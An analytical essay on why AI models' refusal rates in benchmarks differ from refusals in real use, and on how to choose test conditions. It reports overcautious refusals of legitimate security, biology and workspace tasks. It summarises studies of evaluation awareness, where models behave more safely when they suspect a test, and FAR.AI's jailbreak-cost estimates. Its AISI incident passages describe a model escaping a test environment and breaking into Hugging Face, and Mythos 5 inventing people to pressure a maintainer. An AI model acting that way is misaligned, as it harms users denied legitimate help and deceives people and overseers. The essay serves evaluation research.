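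These rates cover the 398 prompts that models should refuse. Each is an average over ten tries per prompt, so shifts of 12 to 28 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's rate probably changed because Google added a filter. None of Gemini's refusals came from the API in May, but almost all of them did in July. On the harmless prompts, all four models stayed within about two points of their earlier results.

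The effect on a capability evaluation would therefore depend on its subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro might score the same in both months on a test of ordinary biology, but it could score much lower in July on a test of virology. Wintermute and colleagues tested all four of these models but give no dates for their runs, so it is hard to know which version of each provider's safeguards was active at the time.

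### Fable 5's biology classifiers

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it made most requests about biology or chemistry fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science.

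As an example of practical science, Anthropic described a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained them for this task, but they did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

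Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier so that people in other fields could use the model while it developed a more precise one, which it thought would take weeks or months. Like the cybersecurity classifiers, the broad classifier had a wide safety margin. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained of harmless requests setting off the safeguards and of sessions stopping partway through a task.

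Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average covers every subject and would have been badly misleading for biology. Most responses in a biology benchmark run on Fable 5 that month would have come from Opus 4.8 if the tester had set up fallback, and would have been refusals otherwise.

By August, Opus 5 was the substitute for biology requests, and Anthropic had revised the classifier. According to Anthropic, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained the classifier on new data, and then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In the company's tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users should notice this mainly when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework,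 and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks.

The 85% figure is a poor guide to how much the results of any one benchmark would change. Fable 5 still fell back on dual-use requests, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If 100 requests fell back before the revision, about 15 would do so after it, and those 15 would probably include most of the professional requests. The revision could therefore completely change results on a test of health questions but might have almost no effect on a test of virology tasks.

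The date of a test and the platform used also matter. Anthropic introduced the new classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. Two testers using Fable 5 on the same day through different companies could therefore have encountered different safeguards.

Anthropic also reports that, as of September, biology is one of the categories in which its classifiers have the lowest false-positive rates. This is compatible with the complaints from researchers, because Anthropic intends to restrict virology and so may count it as correct to block a virologist doing ordinary work. The company charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, so a test with many refusals can still cost money.

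### Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's current guidance groups Fable 5.2, which came out in November, with Fable 5 and 5.1. A large share of dual-use biology requests, including drug design, still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic doesn't recommend any of the three Fable models for professional biology. It directs biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2 instead, through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

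The published scores reflect this division. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Fable 5.2's results on most benchmarks and adds Mythos 5.2's where Fable's safeguards intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, only Mythos 5.2 of the two models has a score, 85.1%. The routine cobra-toxin task in BioSecBench-Refusal involves the same kind of design work, so a scientist with an ordinary account could not expect Mythos's performance on it.

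It is unclear how much worse the scientist would do, because the protein-design comparison has no score for Opus 5, the model that would take over. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, but Anthropic ran that test without safeguards.

Choosing an Opus model used to avoid the biology classifiers. In August, Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would be limited to its Opus-class models for the time being. But according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and also routes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.

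Opus 5 has no biology fallback, but it can still refuse. Its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8, which refused 95% of BioTIER's high-risk and dual-use prompts. A request that falls back from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5 may therefore be refused a second time, in which case the attempt would not measure either model's skill.

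## Why refusals in tests differ from refusals in real use

A model can refuse much more or much less often in a benchmark than in real use, and the direction of the gap often depends on who the user is. A set of virology questions will probably overstate how often Fable 5.2 refuses a student who wants help with an essay, but it may understate how often the model refuses a virologist whose agent works through a long analysis. So any claim that a test overstates or understates refusals should specify which users it applies to.

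### The mix of requests

In the launch text that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model before its release and recorded fallback to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Most of the tasks with fallback were scientific questions. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of real-world work tasks, the rate was 2%.

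| Model and source of the requests | Unit | Share with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, real use (Anthropic) | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Fable 5, Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Fable 5, Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | Tasks | 9% |
| Fable 5, GDPval-AA | Tasks | 2% |
| Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | Output tokens | About 4% |

The 2% fallback rate on work tasks and the 9% rate on exam-style questions come from the same model, evaluator and substitute, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks. An overall refusal rate is an average over kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is. Someone who gave Fable 5 nine work tasks for every exam-style question would see fallback on about 2.7% of all requests (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9%).

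The 8% and 5% figures also use different units. A session counts if it contains even one fallback, and it can contain many requests, whereas an exam question is usually a single request. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a 5% session rate would mean about 0.26% per request. The index therefore probably overstates fallback for the average user by more than the gap between 8% and 5%. Artificial Analysis's 4% figure for Fable 5.1 uses a third unit, the share of output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) that came from the substitutes, so we can't use it to tell whether fallback had become rarer since June.

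For specialists, by contrast, the average over all sessions understates how often they encounter refusals, because people such as security engineers and virologists spend much of the day on requests that most users never make. A benchmark of their own kind of work should give a closer estimate.

Safeguard evaluations are skewed further because many of their prompts imitate an attacker's requests. In September, Scale AI ran 1,849 such prompts, covering 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. But *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) says the people who ask AI models for security help are "overwhelmingly developers, students, and defenders". It gives no figures for this, though it seems likely. A good system should refuse most of the 1,849 prompts, so its refusal rate on them will be far higher than the rate developers and students encounter.

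### Wording and stated purpose

Two people can ask a model for the same thing in different words and get different responses, so it helps to study prompts from people who were trying to complete a task. *Defensive Refusal Bias* does this with 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them overall. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

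The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained security vocabulary such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the students wrote them while doing different tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and none about log analysis. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore be due to the task rather than the vocabulary.

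The authors also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One based only on whether the prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. So the models probably reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to attacks, which its vocabulary contributes to, rather than to particular words.

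The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, for instance by writing that they were on the blue team (the defenders), and 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both security vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. When prompts were reworded to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

The rewording is the closest the study comes to an experiment, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper describes rewording refused prompts, and a model might have answered some of those on a second try without any change. The published rates imply that only around 130 prompts claimed authorisation, so the fall amounts to about ten refusals. The study's pattern-matching detector also makes some errors. The data are good evidence that claiming authorisation did not reduce refusals by these models, but only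 modest evidence that it increased them.

This matters for testers because many benchmark prompts also claim that the target is a practice system or that the work has permission. With models like these, such a claim would not reduce refusals, and it could make the test overstate refusals for people who ask without making one. Training may explain why models ignore these claims. Oathout and colleagues grade a request that begins "I am a penetration tester" by what it asks for, because attackers invent cover stories. A developer who trains a model on grades like these will teach it to give the claim little weight. Newer models may behave differently, and providers now rely more on checking the account than on claims in the prompt about its author.

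Careful wording can also make a test understate refusals. In early trials of *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted code that needed a malware check, and refused to edit them. *1GC-7RC* then added a preamble to every agent's prompt, explaining that the files belonged to the agent and telling it to ignore system reminders that suggested otherwise. The preamble is sensible in a capability evaluation, but a customer who uses the same model without it would still encounter these refusals.

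### Harness and system prompt

Along with the user's request, the model and the safety classifiers receive whatever the harness adds, such as a system prompt (standing instructions), tool descriptions, and the reminders that the preamble told agents to ignore. These additions vary between harnesses.

LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on its full set of biology benchmarks, in 10,552 runs. Fable refused more in the Pi harness than in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on every benchmark. The largest gap was on SpatialBench-Verified, where it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5, by contrast, refused more in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

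Many real users work in Claude Code, so a test in Pi would overstate how often Fable 5.1 refuses them and understate how often Opus 5 does. Neither harness is stricter for both models, so a tester can't apply the same correction to each. LatchBio does not give a cause. The two harnesses may send different amounts of raw data to the classifier, or their system prompts may describe the work differently. Finding the cause would require swapping one component at a time.

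*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside harnesses built for scientific work. GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests on its own, but only 8.7% inside the DrugAgent harness. The share of requests that produced a harmful answer also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%, so the drop in refusals does not show that DrugAgent weakened the safeguards. Both rates can fall together because the paper detects refusals by keyword, and an agent that neither declines nor gives a usable answer is not counted as refusing or as answering harmfully. Testing Luna on its own would therefore overstate how often DrugAgent's users see an explicit refusal, but would not understate how much harmful help they get.

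Another harness in the same paper, CACTUS, had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 refused 10% of requests on its own and 40% inside the harness. The test used 50 requests and an automated attack that searches for a version of each request the model will answer.

There is also some evidence that tools themselves reduce refusals in small open models. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B refused 97.1% of harmful tasks in a plain conversation and Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1%. Framing the task as agent work made little difference. Refusals fell when the models could see the tools for the task, and fell further when they had to use them. A chat-only test would therefore overstate how often agents built on these models refuse harmful work. The same may not be true of harmless work on a commercial model, because the provider's filter could wrongly flag any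 of the tool outputs.

### Length of task

Suppose each step of a task has the same chance p of a refusal or block, independently of the other steps. The share of n-step tasks that finish without a refusal or block is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per step and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of attempts are refused or blocked at least once.

| Chance of a block per step | 10 steps untouched | 40 steps untouched | 100 steps untouched |
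|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 66.9% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 12.9% | 0.6% |

The first row uses the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers refused harmless queries on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 0.05%. At that rate, someone who asks one harmless question would almost never see a refusal, but an agent that makes 100 such requests per task would hit one in about one task in 20. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail.

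A test of single questions will understate refusals for people who delegate long jobs to agents, and a test of long agent tasks will overstate them for people who ask single questions.

The formula is only a rough guide, because the risk is not spread evenly over steps. Most of Fable 5.1's refusals came almost immediately on LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, but after the agent had begun its analysis on the other benchmarks. LatchBio reports that the median run among these later refusals had executed four shell commands before the refusal. In 40% of these runs, the agent had opened an .h5ad file, a format for biological datasets. This suggests that the risk is concentrated at the opening request and when raw data arrives.

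The same average risk per step affects fewer tasks when it is concentrated in some of them. If one task in ten carried a 10% risk at every step and the other nine carried none, the average risk would be 1% per planned step. About 90% of 100-step tasks would then finish unaffected, compared with 37% if every step of every task carried a 1% risk. An evaluator who knows only the average rate per request can't tell these two cases apart, so counting affected tasks directly is better.

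Fable 5.1 also refused all of LatchBio's long-horizon tasks. Their length may be part of the reason, but they may also differ from the short tasks in subject.

### Account, product and date

Refusals also depend on the account used in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's much higher Cybench score after verification suggests that the effect can be large. If most professionals in a field verify their accounts, a test on an ordinary account overstates how often they get refusals. A developer's test with the safeguards off understates refusals for all users. Under Anthropic's verification programmes, at least three groups now have different safeguards: ordinary users, verified security teams and verified life scientists.

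Anthropic's apps use fallback by default, but its API does not. Most evaluators of Fable 5 used the API, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. An API test without fallback overstates how often app users go without an answer, even if the classifier flags the same requests in both products.

The date of a test matters because providers change safeguards without changing the model's name. Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August but kept the name Fable 5. In a later test, LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 was much better at telling dangerous biology tasks from routine ones than earlier versions with the same name. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself, so xAI had probably changed the model or its instructions rather than a separate filter.

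Sometimes the provider changes what it wants to block. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, though requests to write exploits still went to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. A June test of bug-finding would have badly overstated refusals by September, but one of exploit-writing might still have been about right. When a provider tightens its safeguards, as Google seems to have done with Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July, an old test understates refusals.

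### What people do after a refusal

After a refusal, a test harness may stop or send the same prompt again. A person may also reword the request, explain the context, try again later or switch to a different model.

How much rewording a request helps depends on why the system refused. If every rewording had an independent 50% chance of success, one refused request in eight would still be unanswered after three more tries. But if the classifier blocks the whole subject, rewording will help very little. A test that stops at the first refusal therefore overstates how often people end up without help, and the error is probably largest for borderline requests.

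The way a harness retries can also create refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) put examples of earlier refusals into a model's context and then gave it ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of these tasks without the examples, 5.4% after three examples and 14.8% after 20. The effect varied a lot, and Qwen3-30B-A3B never refused more than 1%. The evidence is indirect because the experiment did not retry refused tasks. But it suggests that repeating a prompt in the same conversation could make a test overstate how often a model refuses people who would start a new conversation.

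*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a refusal during the response to a real attack. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its main commercial model, which refused the forensic request. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and completed the analysis, but the refusal had delayed it.

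A benchmark would have recorded this as a failure by the first model. Hugging Face finished the work with another model, so in one sense the benchmark would have overstated the harm. But a refusal rate also leaves out the delay, which can do the most harm during an attack. Bianco argues that few security teams could have switched as quickly, because working with open-weight models is Hugging Face's business. This is a single case from an article that argues for less dependence on commercial models, but it shows that the harm from a refusal depends on what else the user has available.

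How people respond to refusals also distorts the provider's own figures. If someone gets an answer on the third try, the logs show two refusals even though that person got what they wanted. The logs show no refusals for people who have stopped asking Fable about virology because they learned it won't help. Anthropic's figure for Fable sessions may therefore leave out many of the people the safeguards affected most.

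### Evaluation awareness

A model may also refuse more often because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and evidence that models have it does not show that it changes their refusals.

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* provides evidence that a model can recognise when it is being tested. LatchBio removed every mention of testing from one version of BioSecBench-Refusal, then searched each model's reasoning for phrases about things like graders and reference answers. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, used such phrases in 29% of runs. In one run, it guessed that the test was checking whether it would comply with a harmful request. Most of the other models mentioned tests far less, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. LatchBio did not compare refusals in runs with and without these phrases, so we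 don't know whether Kimi K3 refused more when it wrote about being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured how telling models that they are being tested affects refusals. The study gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English and five Indian languages, with one of several notes before each prompt. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points, compared with no note.

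| Note before the prompt | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal, scored AI safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| An AI safety team logs and reviews responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The service logs responses to improve quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The last two notes both mention logging, so the difference between them suggests that the models react to the mention of safety review in particular. In English alone, the explicit note raised refusals by 10.6 points for harmful prompts but only 1.1 for benign ones, which matter more for capability evaluations. A safeguard evaluation that models recognise may therefore overstate how often they refuse harmful requests in real use. But benchmark prompts rarely include such an explicit note, and the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

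Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied unprompted evaluation awareness. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they made the model mention testing especially often. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

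These are correlations, and an alarming prompt might lead a model both to suspect a safety test and to refuse. Comparing runs on the same prompts removes part of this problem. In that comparison, the model still complied in 57.3% of the runs where it mentioned an ability test and 25.2% of those where it mentioned a safety test. The researchers also tested for causation by inserting thoughts about being tested into the model's reasoning, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the results, so that experiment is hard to rely on.

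Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, changed the models' internal activity. They found sentences in which a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and identified the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity differed most between these sentences and the rest of the reasoning. They then held the activity of 5,000 of these neurons at its ordinary average while the model worked. Before this change, the models mentioned testing in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. With the change, they mentioned it in at most 1.4%.

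Refusals fell too in QwQ-32B, the model the researchers studied most closely. Written mentions of testing explained only 4–10% of the drop, and refusals also fell in runs that never mentioned a test. Many of the same neurons also directly make the model more likely to refuse. When the researchers left this direct effect in place, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of testing stayed rare. Awareness that the model didn't write down may explain some of the remainder. Experiments that suppress awareness and then measure refusals can therefore exaggerate how much awareness matters, because they may suppress refusal at the same time.

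The evidence conflicts on how large the effect is. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention testing more often and that this inflates measured safety. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found only a limited effect on behaviour.

Searching a transcript for mentions of a test does not establish whether the model refused because it thought it was being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the difference was still 7 points in one model and 65 in another. However, they trained this behavior deliberately, and it involved coding style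 rather than refusals.

In capability evaluations of commercial models, a model's awareness that it is being tested is probably a minor cause of the gap between refusals in tests and in real use. The largest controlled effect of awareness reported here on benign prompts is about 4 points, while the choice of harness changed Fable 5.1's refusals by more than 30 points. Many refusals also come from a provider's classifier, which does not depend on whether the main model has recognised a test. Awareness matters more in safeguard evaluations, where a model that refuses because it has recognised the test will look safer than it is.

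### Estimating the gap

An evaluator can estimate much of the gap with two comparisons. The evaluator first runs a sample of real requests through the same configuration as the benchmark, with the same model, harness, account and fallback setting, on the same days. Any difference in refusals between the sample and the benchmark comes from the requests, including their subject, wording and length. The evaluator then runs the same real requests in the product that people use. Any difference between the two runs of real requests comes from the harness, the system prompt and the product.

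If there are too few real requests to measure the refusal rate directly, the evaluator can sort the benchmark's tasks by subject and weight each subject by its share of real use. Suppose a system refuses 60% of exploit-writing tasks, 5% of secure-coding tasks and no log-analysis tasks. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give a refusal rate of about 22%. For a team whose work is 5% exploit-writing, 55% secure coding and 40% log analysis, the estimate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.55 × 5% = 5.75%. Reweighting corrects only for the mix of subjects, so the evaluator would still need to check the other causes separately.

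The sample also has to be fairly large. If 300 requests produce no refusals, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per request, which would interrupt most 100-step tasks. For agents it is better to sample whole sessions, but these are harder to replay because the agent may choose a different command whose output is not in the log.

Replaying the recorded steps exactly avoids this problem, but the evaluator may need to remove names or other details first to protect privacy. Since September, users with new accounts on Anthropic's API cannot keep the model's earlier reasoning if they edit a conversation's earlier context. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to stop competitors from copying its models and will apply to all users of future models. An evaluator who edits a logged session may therefore have to drop the reasoning, which could change how the model responds.

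Providers have the best data on refusals in real use, but they mostly publish averages, and outsiders can't see the requests behind them. Security and medical requests are among the most confidential. Some organisations may be unable to send them to a provider that keeps a copy, and Fable 5 launched with compulsory data retention. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use it without retention, and is introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer does any human review by default. This is better for privacy, but a researcher studying professional use would have to approach each customer separately.

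Access is another obstacle. An evaluator without verified status can't run a verified team's requests under that team's safeguards, even if the team is willing to share the requests. The team could count the refusals itself. Bianco already advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse, and they could publish those counts by type of task without revealing any requests.

Evaluators can also write realistic substitutes for private requests, but tidying the wording or explaining the purpose may change the refusal rate. Competitions like the one behind *Defensive Refusal Bias* are a reasonable compromise, because the participants write their own requests and there are no clients to protect. But the participants in that competition were students, and the study covered only single-turn conversations, so its rates may be a poor guide to how often professionals encounter refusals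 when they give an agent a long task.

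## Choosing the model version and access to test

The right version of a model to test depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Running real requests through a product shows what its users get. An evaluator who wants to know how much the model could help a skilled attacker needs a different setup, because such an attacker may find a way round the product's filters.

| Claim | Version to test | What a refusal means |
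|---|---|---|
| What the model could do for a capable and determined user | The model with safeguards lifted, or a helpful-only model | Missing data |
| What ordinary users get | The deployed system, with the users' own product, account type and fallback setting | Part of the result |
| Whether the safeguards hold | The deployed system, under attack | The result |

When the claim is about ability, a refusal is missing data because the attempt ended before the model could show any skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench in July but solved every attempt it didn't refuse, so its pass rate without refusals could have been anything from 9.4% to 100%. The 9.4% would still have been useful to a company considering Sol for penetration testing from an unverified account.

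A claim about a determined user should also specify who that user is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. It cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that model access had no significant effect on completing several stages of the practical work. Lifting the safeguards therefore gives a better measure of the model's skill, but the benchmark score is still not an estimate of harm.

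### Public endpoints and verified accounts

A public endpoint is the connection ordinary customers use to reach a provider's API. Almost anyone with an account can test it, and the results reflect both the model and any filters the provider is running at the time. It is the right choice for claims about ordinary users who also use the API.

It also suits tests of safeguards, since attackers can use the same endpoint. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably get round a model's safeguards (jailbreak it) and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

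The effort needed to break safeguards is more informative here than a refusal rate because attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% per attempt, and Gemini 4 Neon's at 5.7%. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would break Astra's safeguards about half the time and Neon's about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may close the account long before 50 attempts. Still, a claim that safeguards hold means little without some account of how hard the testers tried to break them.

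For claims about ability, the public endpoint is the weakest option because the score may depend more on the provider than on the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models identical biology prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere. At that ratio, if another company's model refused 10% of prompts, an Anthropic model would refuse about 70%. The estimate is very uncertain. An analysis that allows for similarity among answers from the same model gives a range of about 6 to 78 times, or refusal rates of 39% to 90% in the same example. *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the access path rather than the models' weights, and reports that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals have the same reason code. That fits a shared filter, though similar refusal training across Anthropic's models could have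 contributed.

Testing with a verified account measures what vetted professionals can get from the model, and evaluators can apply for an account through the trusted-access programmes. Some blocks remain, so a failed attempt can still mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a safeguard stopped it. Because a determined attacker might steal a verified account or lie to obtain one, scores from such an account are a sensible minimum for what that attacker could achieve.

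### Tests with the safeguards lifted

Developers switch off their filters for a few trusted evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Testing without filters measures ability much more directly than testing through a public or verified account. AISI used such access to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network that an agent has to break into). AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, represents a weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

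AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards of all three models, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats in the abstract that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The results are good evidence of what Astra could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards, but customers with the standard release should not expect the same performance.

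With the filters off, a model may still refuse requests because of its training. Such refusals can't have hurt GPT-6.2 Astra's performance much, since it succeeded every time. Sol's failures are harder to interpret from the score alone, because either a learned refusal or a lack of skill would leave the range unsolved.

Outside evaluators may also receive an early snapshot instead of the final model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave AISI one. Outside testers shared summaries of their first findings so that Anthropic could try to reproduce them and compare results between the snapshots and the final versions. This comparison is useful because training after the snapshot could change both the model's skill and its refusals.

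Unfiltered testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and made up people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI lists several causes, including the open internet access and an error in the instructions that made the task look impossible in some runs, so it isn't clear how much the missing classifiers mattered.

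AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI had resumed most testing by October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations. A small evaluator that obtains unfiltered access would need similar precautions, and may find them harder to arrange than the access.

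### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model should avoid most of the refusals that remain when the filters are off, but few outsiders can use one. Testing one comes closest to measuring what a model can do when it attempts the task. This is especially useful for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests.

One objection to testing a helpful-only model is that customers don't get that model, and its different training may have changed its abilities as well as its willingness to help. David and Gervais tested a modified Llama that solved nothing, which gives this worry some support, though that version was made by changing a finished model rather than by leaving out refusal training.

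A score full of refusals, however, is even weaker evidence about the risk. Suppose a shipped model refuses 90% of a set of hacking tasks and solves the rest, for a score of 10%. Someone who got past its safeguards might get it to solve anywhere from 10% to 100% of the tasks. If the helpful-only version solves 85%, and its different training could have shifted that by 10 points either way, the range narrows to 75–95%.

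I think this reply is right for claims about risk, but the helpful-only score is an estimate, not an upper limit. If the different training made the helpful-only version less capable, the shipped version could score higher once somebody bypassed its safeguards. An evaluator can check for this by giving both versions ordinary tasks that neither refuses. Similar scores would make the helpful-only version a reasonable substitute.

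A helpful-only version is no use when the safeguard is a gap in the model's knowledge. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this works well in open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, may undo it. A model trained this way might attempt every task and fail. The tester would have to fine-tune it to find out what a determined user could do with it.

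### Reporting results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents FAR.AI's case for reporting tests from both before and after a developer applies safeguards. A model may seem safe only because it lacks skill, and then nobody knows whether its safeguards would be good enough for a more capable successor. Or it may seem safe because its safeguards work, and then the danger if they fail depends on skills that the test did not measure.

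Bowen and colleagues' example used four models that are now old. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they used WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger filters. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with 50% of these, and the other three with less than 15%. The WMDP-Chem scores alone would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1, which scored about as high but refused far more of the realistic requests.

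Bowen and colleagues called GPT-4o a serious concern because it exceeded their thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, though they say both thresholds are arbitrary. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and the method is also dated. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it redirected most chemistry requests to another model, so even harmless questions might not have measured Fable's own knowledge.

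Company practice was uneven at the time. OpenAI had reported tests of o1 with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term. Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include both kinds of evidence. Anthropic based its capability assessment for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Mythos 5. The card for the 5.1 models also covers Anthropic's chat product, where Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for a test of online influence campaigns. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the biology assessment was about Mythos 5.1 and that the classifiers are one of the main protections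 against misuse.

OpenAI (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Both conditions are about ability, so refusals should not count in a model's favour. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles difficult harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

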